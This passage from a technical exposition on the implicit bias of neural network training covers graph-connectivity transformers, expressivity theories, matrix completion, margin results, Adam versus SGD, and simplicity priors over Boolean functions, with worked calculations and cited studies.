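Removing too many graphs hurt performance. After training on graphs with diameters up to two, the network solved chains of the length it had seen but failed on longer ones that were still within its limit. With diameters up to four, it struggled on both. It did best with a cutoff of three, so it needed examples at its limit and few or none beyond it.

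The failure with a cutoff of two is a case of selection among solutions that fit the training data. Setting W to the identity matrix fits those training graphs and also works on diameter three, but training found weights that work only up to the diameters in the examples. The identity matrix has a description about as short as possible, so a general bias toward weights with short descriptions should have produced the opposite result.

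The restriction also helped the standard two-layer transformer that had failed at the outset. When Ye and colleagues trained it again using only random 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most nine, it generalised to the two-chain graphs and did better on the two-clique graphs. This is the best evidence that the mechanism extends beyond the simplified model, but it comes from a small network on small graphs. The test also does not measure the two channels inside a standard transformer, where the weights do not divide so simply.

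### A deeper network on the same data

Adding a third layer raises the limit from 9 edges to 27. No path in a 20-node graph has more than 19 edges, so every training graph would be within the limit. The analysis therefore suggests that a three-layer network should learn the algorithm without filtering. But Ye and colleagues mention that they also tried adding layers to the standard transformer in the original experiments, and that none of the models generalised.

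They take the results on small diameters as a sign that extra depth alone does not produce an algorithm, since a deeper network may get no training examples near its new limit. That would explain a failure on paths longer than any in the training data, but not on chains with nine edges, because a billion random 20-node graphs include many paths of that length. The deeper networks may have failed for reasons outside the theory, such as being hard to optimise, but the mention of them is too brief to tell.

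This case shows why comparisons between shallow and deep networks trained on the same data are hard to interpret. If the deeper network learns an algorithm where the shallow one learns a heuristic, it may be no more biased toward algorithms. The extra layers may have raised its limit enough for the algorithm to handle the training data.

Making a network wider does not have the same effect. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers on pairs of nodes from one fixed graph with one-way edges, then tested them on other pairs from the same graph. The networks were not given the graph and had to infer its structure from the answers for the training pairs. Roy and Saparov varied the width, meaning how many numbers represent each node, from 32 to 1,024. Wider networks generalised better on a two-dimensional grid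 of 100 nodes, but there was no comparable improvement on ten separate chains of ten nodes.

In a grid where each node has two coordinates and edges only lead towards higher ones, a short rule decides whether a path exists, which is that neither coordinate may decrease from start to goal. A single coordinate gives no such rule for separate chains, because a node can be further along than another but on a different chain. When the number of chains was fixed, more nodes helped, and Roy and Saparov found that networks gained more from larger graphs than from larger models.

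### Expressivity theory against trained transformers

Researchers often use theories of what transformers can represent to predict what transformers will learn. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, tested seven theories against experiments on 19 tasks. Six are about what transformers can compute, and one is about what they can learn. Altabaa and colleagues worked out whether each theory implies that each task is easy or hard. They then trained a four-layer transformer on up to 65,536 examples, with inputs of size 8 to 256, and counted a task as easy if training succeeded at the largest input size with at least one of five random seeds.

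| Theory | What it treats as easy for a transformer | Predictions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | programs that move information only by counting earlier tokens | 16 of 19 |
| Star-free | patterns that depend on order but need no periodic counting | 15 of 19 |
| AC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 |
| BAPO | tasks that pass little information from earlier to later tokens | 12 of 19 |
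| TC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth that can also count and compare | 10 of 19 |
| MPC | machines that exchange messages in a fixed number of rounds | 10 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | functions whose output few single-bit changes affect | 6 of 9 |

Eleven of the 19 tasks were hard, so predicting that every task would be hard would have been right more often than either TC⁰ or MPC. Both theories predicted that 17 tasks would be easy, but only eight of those were. Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of difficulty were generally much more reliable than predictions of ease, as expected if being able to represent a solution is necessary but not sufficient for learning it.

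A prediction that a task is hard can be correct for the wrong reason. On parity, for example, the networks did not fit their training data, which points to a problem with optimisation. On binary addition, they succeeded only at small sizes, and their accuracy varied widely between seeds and rose with more data, much as in the ten-digit contest. C-RASP had the best record, but it wrongly ruled out a task in which the network finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Small transformers learned this task, and some still succeeded on inputs eight times as long as any in training.

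In some cases, theory better predicts the depth that transformers need in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to recognise regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading. The depth needed in training closely matched the depth their theory requires.

Connectivity was among the hardest tasks that Altabaa and colleagues tested. It is hard according to all six theories of what transformers can compute, and the trained networks failed even on graphs with eight nodes. But the theories are about graphs of unlimited size, and no path in an eight-node graph has more than seven edges. Two layers of the simplified transformer can handle paths that long, although Altabaa and colleagues present the graph to the network differently.

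Differences in training may explain much of the contrast with Ye and colleagues, whose networks saw about 15,000 times as many graphs and received a correct answer for every pair of nodes in each one. Altabaa and colleagues gave one answer per graph. Their networks also failed at first on a simpler task, checking whether a particular edge is in the graph, but learned it once the training signal covered every edge. Altabaa and colleagues did not report making the same change to the training signal for connectivity, which would directly test whether that signal causes the eight-node failures.

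## Matrix completion: the preference of gradient descent, worked out

In the connectivity case, the loss explained much of what training found. When many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, they all have the same loss, so which one training finds has to depend on the path it takes. In very small models, we can work out that path by hand.

### One equation and two weights

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights w1 and w2 and adds the results. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct output 5, so an exact fit needs w1 + 2·w2 = 5. A smaller model with only w1 has a single solution, w1 = 5. In the larger model, the same solution is (w1, w2) = (5, 0), one point on an infinite line of exact fits that also includes (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). For the new input (1, 0), these three solutions give different outputs of 5, 1 and 0, respectively.

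Gradient descent on both weights, starting from zero, reaches (1, 2). Let r = w1 + 2·w2 − 5 be the error, and let the loss be r²/2. The slope of the loss is r for the first weight and 2r for the second. The second weight therefore moves twice as far as the first at each step, so the weights stay on the line through zero in the direction (1, 2). That line crosses the line of exact fits only at (1, 2).

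This is also the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. Every exact fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and its sum of squares is 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t is zero. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) gives the general argument. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain in the span of those inputs (the set of their weighted sums). The only exact fit in that span is the one with the smallest norm.

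The solution depends on where training starts. The updates still move the weights only along (1, 2), so training from (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4), the exact fit nearest to that starting point.

### The same weights written as squares

We now write each weight as a difference of two squares, w = u² − v², and run gradient descent on the u's and v's. Every number is a difference of two squares, so the model can compute the same functions as before. If all the u's and v's start at the same value, both weights start at zero, as before.

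Writing each weight w in terms of u and v changes how fast it can move. By the chain rule, the slope for u is the slope for w multiplied by 2u, so each u grows at a rate proportional to its own size, like money earning compound interest. The second input is twice the first, so the second u grows at twice the rate. By the time the first has grown by a factor of k, the second has grown by a factor of k². Starting from 0.01, the first u grows about 13-fold and the second about 158-fold before the model fits the example, while the v's shrink towards zero.

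With very small steps, the calculation gives these results:

| Starting value of every u and v | Solution reached (w1, w2) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

As the starting value shrinks, the solution approaches (0, 2.5). This is the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). It is also sparse, meaning that some weights are zero. Gunasekar and colleagues prove the general rule for weights written as single squares, provided that training converges to an exact fit. The rule extends to differences of squares if we treat v² as a separate weight on the negated input.

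All four rows have the same hypothesis space, initial function and optimiser. Only the starting size differs, and it moves the solution from the minimum of one norm almost to the minimum of another. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) describes it as conventional wisdom that implicit bias comes from the optimiser and the model together, and this example shows why.

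### Filling in a table

Matrix completion means filling in a table of numbers from a few known entries. The rows might be viewers and the columns films, with a rating wherever a viewer has seen a film. The known entries are the training data and the missing ones are the test data.

The task is possible only if the table has some structure, and the usual assumption is low rank. A table has rank 1 if every row is a multiple of one row. It has rank r if r is the smallest number of rank-1 tables that add up to it. A rank-1 table with 100 rows and 100 columns takes only 199 numbers to describe, compared with 10,000 for an arbitrary one.

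If gradient descent adjusts the matrix entries directly, starting from zero, the missing entries stay at zero. They do not affect the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to them is zero. As in the two-weight model, the result has the smallest sum of squares of any matrix that fits the observed entries, but it is useless for predicting the missing ones.

Factorisation changes this. We write the table W as a product of two matrices, W = W2·W1, and train the entries of both. This is a two-layer neural network with no nonlinear step between the layers. If both factors are 100 × 100, their product can be any 100 × 100 table, so factorising does not exclude any solution. Gunasekar and colleagues nevertheless found that training the factors led to good reconstructions. In one experiment, they used 300 measurements of a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, each a random weighted sum of its entries.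 Gradient descent on full-sized factors, with small steps and a start near zero, recovered the matrix well.

They conjectured that gradient descent on full-sized factors converges to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm as the step size and the initial factors shrink toward zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Any matrix can be split into rank-1 patterns at right angles to each other, and its singular values are the strengths of those patterns. The nuclear norm plays the same role for matrices as the sum of absolute values does for lists of weights. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same product. The example with squares is such a case because diagonal matrices commute, but the measurement matrices in a completion problem usually don't.

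### Why singular values grow one after another

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out how fast each singular value moves when the table is a product of N matrices. The speed of a singular value σ is

N · σ^(2 − 2/N) × (the pull of the data on its pattern),

where the pull is how steeply the loss falls as that pattern gets stronger. The formula holds for tiny steps and for factors that start in balance with each other, which is roughly true of any start near zero. With one matrix and no factorisation, the speed does not depend on σ. With two, it is proportional to σ, which gives the same compound growth as the squares. With more factors, small singular values are held back even further.

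Suppose two patterns both start at 0.001, the patterns themselves stay fixed, and the data pull on the second half as hard as on the first. When the first singular value reaches 1, the second has reached:

| Number of factors | Second singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.004 |

Once the first pattern fits its part of the data, the gradient on it shrinks, and the remaining error makes the next pattern grow. Training therefore passes through matrices that are close to rank 1, then rank 2, and so on, and it can stop as soon as the known entries fit. Arora and colleagues saw this when completing a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 known entries. The singular values of the learned matrix barely moved at first and then rose quickly, and the change was sharper with three factors than with two.

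They also tested the conjecture. When many entries are known, the true matrix is itself the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, so a preference for low rank and a preference for a small nuclear norm select the same matrix. The two can differ only when few entries are known, and in that case gradient descent reached matrices with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Effective rank is a smooth version of rank, which equals 2 for two equal singular values and falls towards 1 as one becomes much larger than the other. The preference for low effective rank was stronger with three factors than with two, and when few entries were known, the deeper factorisations recovered the missing ones much more accurately.

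*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gave an explicit counterexample, a 4 × 4 table with six known entries, each either 1 or 100. Filling the gaps with more 1s and 100s can give an exact fit of rank 2 with a nuclear norm of 400, the smallest of any exact fit. A rank-1 fit needs 10,000 in some of the gaps, which raises the nuclear norm to 20,002. With tiny steps and a starting point that approaches zero, gradient descent converges to the rank-1 fit.

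### A table in which every norm grows

This left open the possibility that training minimises some other norm. Razin and Cohen ruled that out with a 2 × 2 table whose top row is (x, 1) and bottom row is (1, 0), where x is the missing entry.

The determinant of a 2 × 2 table is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. Here it is x·0 − 1·1 = −1, whatever x is. The product of the two singular values is the absolute value of the determinant, so it is always 1. If x is 0, both singular values are 1. If x is 10, they are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the table is much closer to rank 1. The norm is therefore small only when x is small, but the effective rank is low only when x is very large.

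The outcome depends on the sign of the determinant at the start, which is positive half the time for common random starts. The determinant can change sign only by passing through zero, which would require a singular value to reach zero. But in a factorised model, a shrinking singular value slows down as it nears zero and never reaches it. A determinant that starts positive therefore stays positive, although every exact fit has a determinant of −1.

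Training can then approach an exact fit only by sending x to infinity. If all three known entries are within 0.01 of their targets, the product of the two entries near 1 is at least 0.98. The determinant is positive only if x times the bottom-right entry is larger than this product. Since the bottom-right entry is at most 0.01 in size, x must be at least 98 in size. With errors of at most 0.001, it must be at least 998. As the loss falls to zero, every norm of the table grows without limit and the effective rank falls towards 1.

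Starting closer to zero does not help, because shrinking the starting table leaves the sign of its determinant unchanged. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss converges to zero for two factors that start at a small multiple of the identity matrix. For other starts and depths, they rely on experiments, in which the missing entry grew as the loss fell. The effect also persists under small changes to the data. If the bottom-right entry is a small nonzero number, the norms stay finite but can still end up far above their minimum.

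By most ordinary standards, the simplest way to complete this table is to put 0 in the gap. Training can never reach that solution from half of all starting points. In large tables, low rank and a short description usually go together, because a low-rank table can be built from a few patterns, which take fewer numbers to write down than the full table. In this table they do not go together, and training lowers the effective rank.

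Gradient descent doesn't always select the lowest-rank solution either. Arora and colleagues construct problems with commuting measurements in which training that starts from a multiple of the identity matrix and converges to an exact fit ends at a rank-2 matrix, even though a rank-1 matrix fits the same measurements. The speed formula explains both this case and the 2 × 2 table better than any single quantity that training might be minimising.

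### The margin in classification

The examples so far have numerical targets, which the weights can match exactly. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. With the usual logistic loss, the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the output grows but never reaches zero. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent therefore increases the weights forever. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten doesn't move its boundary, so the boundary depends only on the direction in which the weights grow.

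Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this direction converges to the direction of the maximum-margin separator, even though the loss has no term for the margin. This separator is the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough, whereas in the two-weight model the starting point affected which exact fit training reached.

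This happens because an example's influence shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident about it. If one example is at distance 1 from the boundary and another is at distance 2, then when the weight vector has length 10, their influences on the next update are proportional to e^(−10) and e^(−20), so the nearer one has about 22,000 times as much influence. Eventually only the examples nearest to the boundary determine the direction of the weights, and the updates move the boundary as far from those examples as possible.

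The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the error in the direction is usually proportional to 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why further training can improve a classifier that already gets every training example right.

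*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains how this result leads to a guarantee about new data. Standard theorems bound the test error of linear classifiers that have a large margin, and gradient descent finds the largest margin available. The guarantee weakens as that margin shrinks, and if the classes nearly touch, even the best separator has a small margin.

### Adam selects different features

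Soudry and colleagues note that their result is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, a popular alternative, has a different bias. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the two-weight model, the second slope is always twice the first, and the division cancels the difference. Both weights then move equally far and, with small steps, end near (1.67, 1.67), the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar earlier result for linear classifiers, in which Adam also converges to a maximum-margin separator, but one that limits the largest weight instead of the sum of squares.

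Vasudeva and colleagues asked what this does in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. In their data, one class is a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other is two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. They prove that gradient descent turns every hidden unit to face left or right, which produces a straight boundary that ignores vertical position. A simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient also turns some units diagonally, and its boundary is bent.

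The theorems assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, so they do not describe a choice among networks that fit a finite training set equally well. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and the usual loss, the boundaries again differed in shape, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32% higher.

Differences were much larger when the training data contained a shortcut. In one task, networks were trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and 2s, and a small patch in the corner of each image was red for one class and green for the other. Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of them correctly, compared with 86% for the one trained with Adam. A purely linear model made the same prediction as the SGD network on 95.5% of test images and the same prediction as the Adam network on 84%.

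Another task joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, while the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. On the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised these to 71.04% and 84.66%. The SGD network had therefore learned a good deal about vehicles, but its original last layer hardly used that information.

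In these experiments, SGD favoured simple functions more than Adam did. Vasudeva and colleagues don't conclude that Adam is better in general, because simple functions can do well when the test data resemble the training data. But anyone who claims that training finds simple solutions needs to name the optimiser, particularly since Adam is standard for large language models.

### Many networks for one function

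Training also selects among networks that compute the same function. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies a target proportional to the input's component along one direction, such as x1. Two hidden units can represent it, because x1 = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1), but only if one unit points along the target direction and the other directly against it. Four units can represent it in infinitely many other ways. For instance, one pair can compute x1 + x2 and the other x1 − x2, and half their sum is x1. All these networks give the right output for every input, so their gradients are zero and training that started at one of them would stay there.

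Tsikouras and colleagues prove that SGD started from small enough weights brings every unit close to the target direction or its opposite, with high probability. At first, the network outputs almost zero, so the error is almost entirely the target. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, the average update to each unit is then along the target line, whichever way the unit points. The unit's component along that line grows while the rest stays tiny. In an experiment with 1,000 hidden units, all were aligned from step 4,340 onwards, about 2,000 steps before the network fitted the target closely.

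The aligned networks include those with the smallest sum of squared weights among all exact representations. This property does not determine the share each unit contributes, which depends on the starting weights. In 60 runs with 4 to 64 units, a formula based on the starting weights predicted each unit's share with correlations of at least 0.948. No measure of a function's simplicity can explain the differences in these shares, because the networks all compute the same function. The theorem covers only linear targets, normally distributed inputs and small starting weights.

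Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, found a similar dependence on the starting weights in networks whose hidden units square their inputs. Rotating the units together leaves the function unchanged, so the solutions form a continuous family. When SGD takes small steps and uses a new example for each, it reaches the solution closest to its random starting weights, as training from (4, 0) did in the two-weight model.

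### Finite steps and deep networks

Most of these calculations assume very small steps. Larger steps also affect which solution is selected, because if a step is too long for the curvature around a solution, the weights overshoot and move away from it. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) shows that, for a given overall curvature, SGD can take longer steps without leaving a solution if the training examples share the directions in which the loss curves. A network that memorises each example in a separate hidden unit has no such shared directions, so SGD is more likely to leave it than a network that uses common features. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a variant that computes the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss, makes the condition for staying at a solution stricter. But the analysis covers only the neighbourhood of a solution, so it can't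 predict which solution training will reach.

The least-norm argument fails in deep nonlinear networks because it requires every update to be a weighted sum of the training inputs. In a deep network, the gradient for one layer also depends on the current weights in the other layers, so the weights do not stay in any span fixed in advance by the data.

More of the maximum-margin result carries over to deeper networks. According to the literature review by Vasudeva and colleagues, it partly extends to deeper classifiers in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Gradient descent on such a network converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A network can meet these conditions without having the largest margin, just as a slope can be zero away from the highest peak. Several different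 networks may meet them, and the theorem does not determine which features the chosen network uses.

Low rank has no obvious meaning for a network that is not a single matrix. Razin and Cohen tried extending the idea to tables with more than two dimensions. Factorising such a table corresponds to a particular kind of nonlinear network, and gradient descent again tended towards low rank, suitably defined. They hypothesise that the same idea extends to standard networks.

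The assumption that the starting values approach zero is also far from practice. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, the results with two factors kept changing as the starting values shrank, while those with three or four did not. The researchers suggest that two factors might eventually show as strong a preference for low rank as three or four, but only from starting values far smaller than deep learning normally uses.

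## Boolean functions from random weights: a simplicity prior that can be measured

In matrix completion, the preference for low rank came from the path that gradient descent takes. A network can also be biased towards some functions before training, if its parameter-function map sends more weight settings to them than to others. Drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appears shows how large this bias is.

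### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random weights for a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. The network has 2,001 weights and thresholds and can represent almost every function of seven bits. For each draw, they ran all 128 possible inputs through the network and recorded the outputs as a 128-bit string, which identifies the function. Their largest sample had ten billion draws.

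If all 2^128 functions of seven bits (about 3.4 × 10^38) were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten billion draws would be about one in seven billion billion. Instead, some functions came up again and again. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by how often they appeared, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law,

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 · r),

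where r is the rank. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1.1% of draws and the hundredth in about 0.01%. The formula has no adjustable constants, because 88.7 is simply the number that makes the probabilities of all 2^128 functions add up to about one. Changing the distribution of the random weights hardly affected the curve.

Ten billion draws can only reveal functions with a probability of at least about 10^−10, or roughly the first hundred million ranks under Zipf's law. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 powers of ten, but for about 30 of those they are extrapolating beyond their samples. Zipf's law also implies that the hundred million most common functions together account for only about a fifth of all draws.

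The researchers scored each function's 128-bit string with a complexity measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm of 1976. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and splits it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. The score is log2(128), which is 7, times the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards. Strings of all zeros or all ones score 7 by definition. The function "the first bit is 1" gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which splits into three words and scores 21. Every function with a high probability had a low score.

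### Why a common function has a short description

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound had already worked well for maps as different as RNA folding and the pricing of financial options.

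The idealised argument behind it starts with the probability of every function, which could in principle be calculated from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. A standard coding method gives each function a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, so a function that appears once in 1,024 draws gets about ten bits. A program can rebuild the function from that codeword and a description of the network. The length of the shortest program for the function, K(f), is therefore at most log2(1/P(f)) + c bits, where c covers the network and the decoding. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), so a function with no short description cannot be common.

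The argument doesn't run the other way, and a function with a short program may still be very rare. It also doesn't prove that a network has any bias. A map that gave every function the same probability of 2^−128 would satisfy the bound too. As Valle Pérez and colleagues put it, the bound describes what a bias must look like if there is one. They list five conditions for it to apply:

- the map itself has a short description
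- many more weight settings exist than functions
- the number of functions is large
- the map is nonlinear
- its outputs are not mostly pseudorandom, since compression algorithms overrate the complexity of such strings

The first condition is a problem for a network this small. A table with 128 rows never needs much more than 128 bits, and describing the network and the decoding procedure could easily take more, in which case the theorem rules out nothing. The constant matters less as the number of inputs grows, because the table doubles in length with each extra input while the description of the network grows only slowly. For seven inputs, the evidence for a simplicity bias therefore comes from the measured frequencies.

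### A simple rule against 2^64 rivals

Bayes' rule combines this prior with the training data. If S is the training set, then

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S).

The likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if f fits every training example and 0 if it doesn't. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, so it is the same for every f. Seeing the data therefore doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two functions that both fit.

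Suppose the training set covers 64 of the 128 rows, all of them agree with the rule "the first bit is 1", and K is 21 for this rule. A function that matches those 64 rows but follows no pattern on the others has a K close to 128. Under an idealised prior of exactly 2^(−K), the rule is about 10^32 times as probable as that function.

But 2^64 functions fit the known rows, and nearly all of them are patternless. A fair comparison has to put the rule against all of them together:

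| Prior | Odds of the rule against one patternless rival | Odds of the rule against all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−K) | 1.6 × 10^32 to 1 | 9 × 10^12 to 1 |
| proportional to 2^(−K/2) | 1.3 × 10^16 to 1 | 1 to 1,400 |

In the second row, the rule is still far more probable than any single alternative, yet the learner will almost always return a patternless function, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. A prior of 2^(−K) exactly cancels this growth, but a prior of 2^(−K/2) only partly offsets it, so complex functions together hold most of the probability.

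Even with the stronger prior, the learner can make mistakes, mostly by choosing a function that nearly matches the rule. Describing the function "the first bit is 1, except on the input 0110101" takes six more bits than describing the rule, to specify which of the 64 unseen rows is the exception, plus the bits needed to encode that there is an exception. There are 64 such functions, so together they can have almost as much weight as the rule.

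### Predicting which functions training finds

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of calculation predicts the results of training. Their network had ten hidden layers of 40 units and used the tanh activation, an S-shaped function that keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. From 100 million random draws of the weights, they estimated P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K. With weights of ordinary size, P(K) was nearly flat, so random weights were about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one, even though complex functions are far more numerous.

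They then predicted the complexity of the function that a trained network computes, averaged over training sets of m examples, from the product

P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m.

The second factor is the probability that a function with error rate ε fits all m random examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. Mingard and colleagues averaged this factor over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, because these are by far the most likely to fit. The first factor depends only on the architecture and the second only on the data, so the prediction uses no information about gradient descent.

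For comparison, they trained networks from 1,000 starting points for each of three target functions. The prediction captured the main features of the resulting distributions, including how they moved towards the target's complexity as the training set grew. Using one function or fifty at each level instead of five made little difference. The networks were trained with a variant of SGD that trains more often on examples the network has been getting wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced this variant because plain SGD often failed to fit all the training data, so the match does not directly show that the prediction holds for plain SGD.

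Valle Pérez and colleagues also compared individual functions. They trained on 118 of the 128 rows, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit. Both the SGD variant and Adam found each function with a frequency close to its Bayesian probability, with some scatter. They calculated the Bayesian probabilities from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. The agreement was good when they assumed a standard deviation of 10 for the weights but much worse with 1, so a good match partly reflects the choice of prior. Separate tests are needed to determine whether SGD samples from such a prior in image classifiers.

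### Weakening the bias

Some other property of the network could explain the correlation between simplicity and good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the architecture fixed. They raised the standard deviation of the random weights in a deep tanh network from 1 to 8, which is large enough to put the network in a chaotic regime. In this regime, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

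The chaotic network was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Its simplest functions were an estimated 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions so outnumber simple ones that random weights still mostly gave complex functions, as in the second row of the table above. After training on 64 rows, the chaotic networks made many more errors on simple targets than the ordinary ones did. They typically found functions more complex than the target, whereas the ordinary networks most often found simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets.

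In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained on 100 rows and discarded any solution above a chosen level of complexity. As they relaxed the limit, the error of a learner that picks at random among all functions that fit rose steadily, as classical theory predicts for a growing hypothesis space. The ordinary network's error hardly changed once the limit had passed the complexity of the target, because the network almost never produced the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples, none of its solutions had a complexity score much above 70, while the chaotic network never produced one much below 70.

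Changing the size of the starting weights affects how training proceeds as well as the prior. In matrix completion, the starting size alone was enough to change the solution, so the higher error of the chaotic networks could have come partly from training. The better evidence for the prior's effect is that the same formula predicted the results for both networks when only P(K) was changed to match each one.

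The effect also appeared with images. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and test error rose as they increased the size of the starting weights or the number of layers. With handwritten digits, the gap between networks with stronger and weaker biases narrowed when they randomised a quarter or half of the labels, as it had for complex Boolean targets. They could not calculate the likelihoods for data this large, so this evidence is only qualitative.

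A simplicity bias can also be so strong that the learner misses complex targets. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) argues that a prior that follows Zipf's law strikes the right balance. A flatter prior guarantees some error on new data, and a steeper one underfits many targets.

### Which parts of a network set its preferred complexity

The chaotic networks show that neural networks do not automatically have a preference for simplicity strong enough to be useful. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues looked for the components that produce this preference. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a grid of points in the plane, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured each image's complexity by the frequencies of the waves needed to build it, the degree of the polynomials needed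 to build it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of a random network's function |
|---|---|
| ReLU activations | keep it low at any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activations | let it rise sharply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual connections | push it to some of the lowest levels |
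| Multiplying internal signals together | raises it, even with ReLU |
| Width | none |

Most of these effects are simple to explain. Multiplying all the weights and thresholds of a ReLU layer by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing its shape, but the same change makes a tanh unit switch abruptly from −1 to 1. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network to a standard spread, so the size of the weights no longer matters. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets signals bypass the nonlinear step.

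Depth affects tanh and ReLU networks differently, which fits the Boolean results. Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks became more chaotic with depth. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' ReLU networks, going beyond two hidden layers moved the distribution towards lower complexity.

Teney and colleagues also built a network that is not biased towards any frequency. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless. They conclude that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which is low for the popular ones. Designers have spent decades keeping the architectures that generalise well, so some of the simplicity bias in today's networks comes from that selection. A low preferred complexity is not always an advantage, and Teney and colleagues report that architectures with a higher one can learn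 complex functions such as modular arithmetic.

Some of the tanh networks in these experiments had weights up to 50 times the usual starting size, so the most extreme results do not represent normal practice. Matching complexity is also not enough for good generalisation, because two architectures with the same complexity score can produce visibly different patterns.

### Parity and long inputs

Teney and colleagues found that random transformers also produce low-complexity sequences. Yet transformers consistently fail to learn parity, although it has a short program and they can represent it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) cites Chiang and Cholak (2022) as showing that a transformer with layer normalisation can compute parity.

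A better guide to what transformers learn is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function on a particular input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped. For three bits, this gives:

| Function | Sensitivity on 000 | Sensitivity on 011 | Average over all eight inputs | Inputs with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Majority (at least two bits are 1) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
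| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

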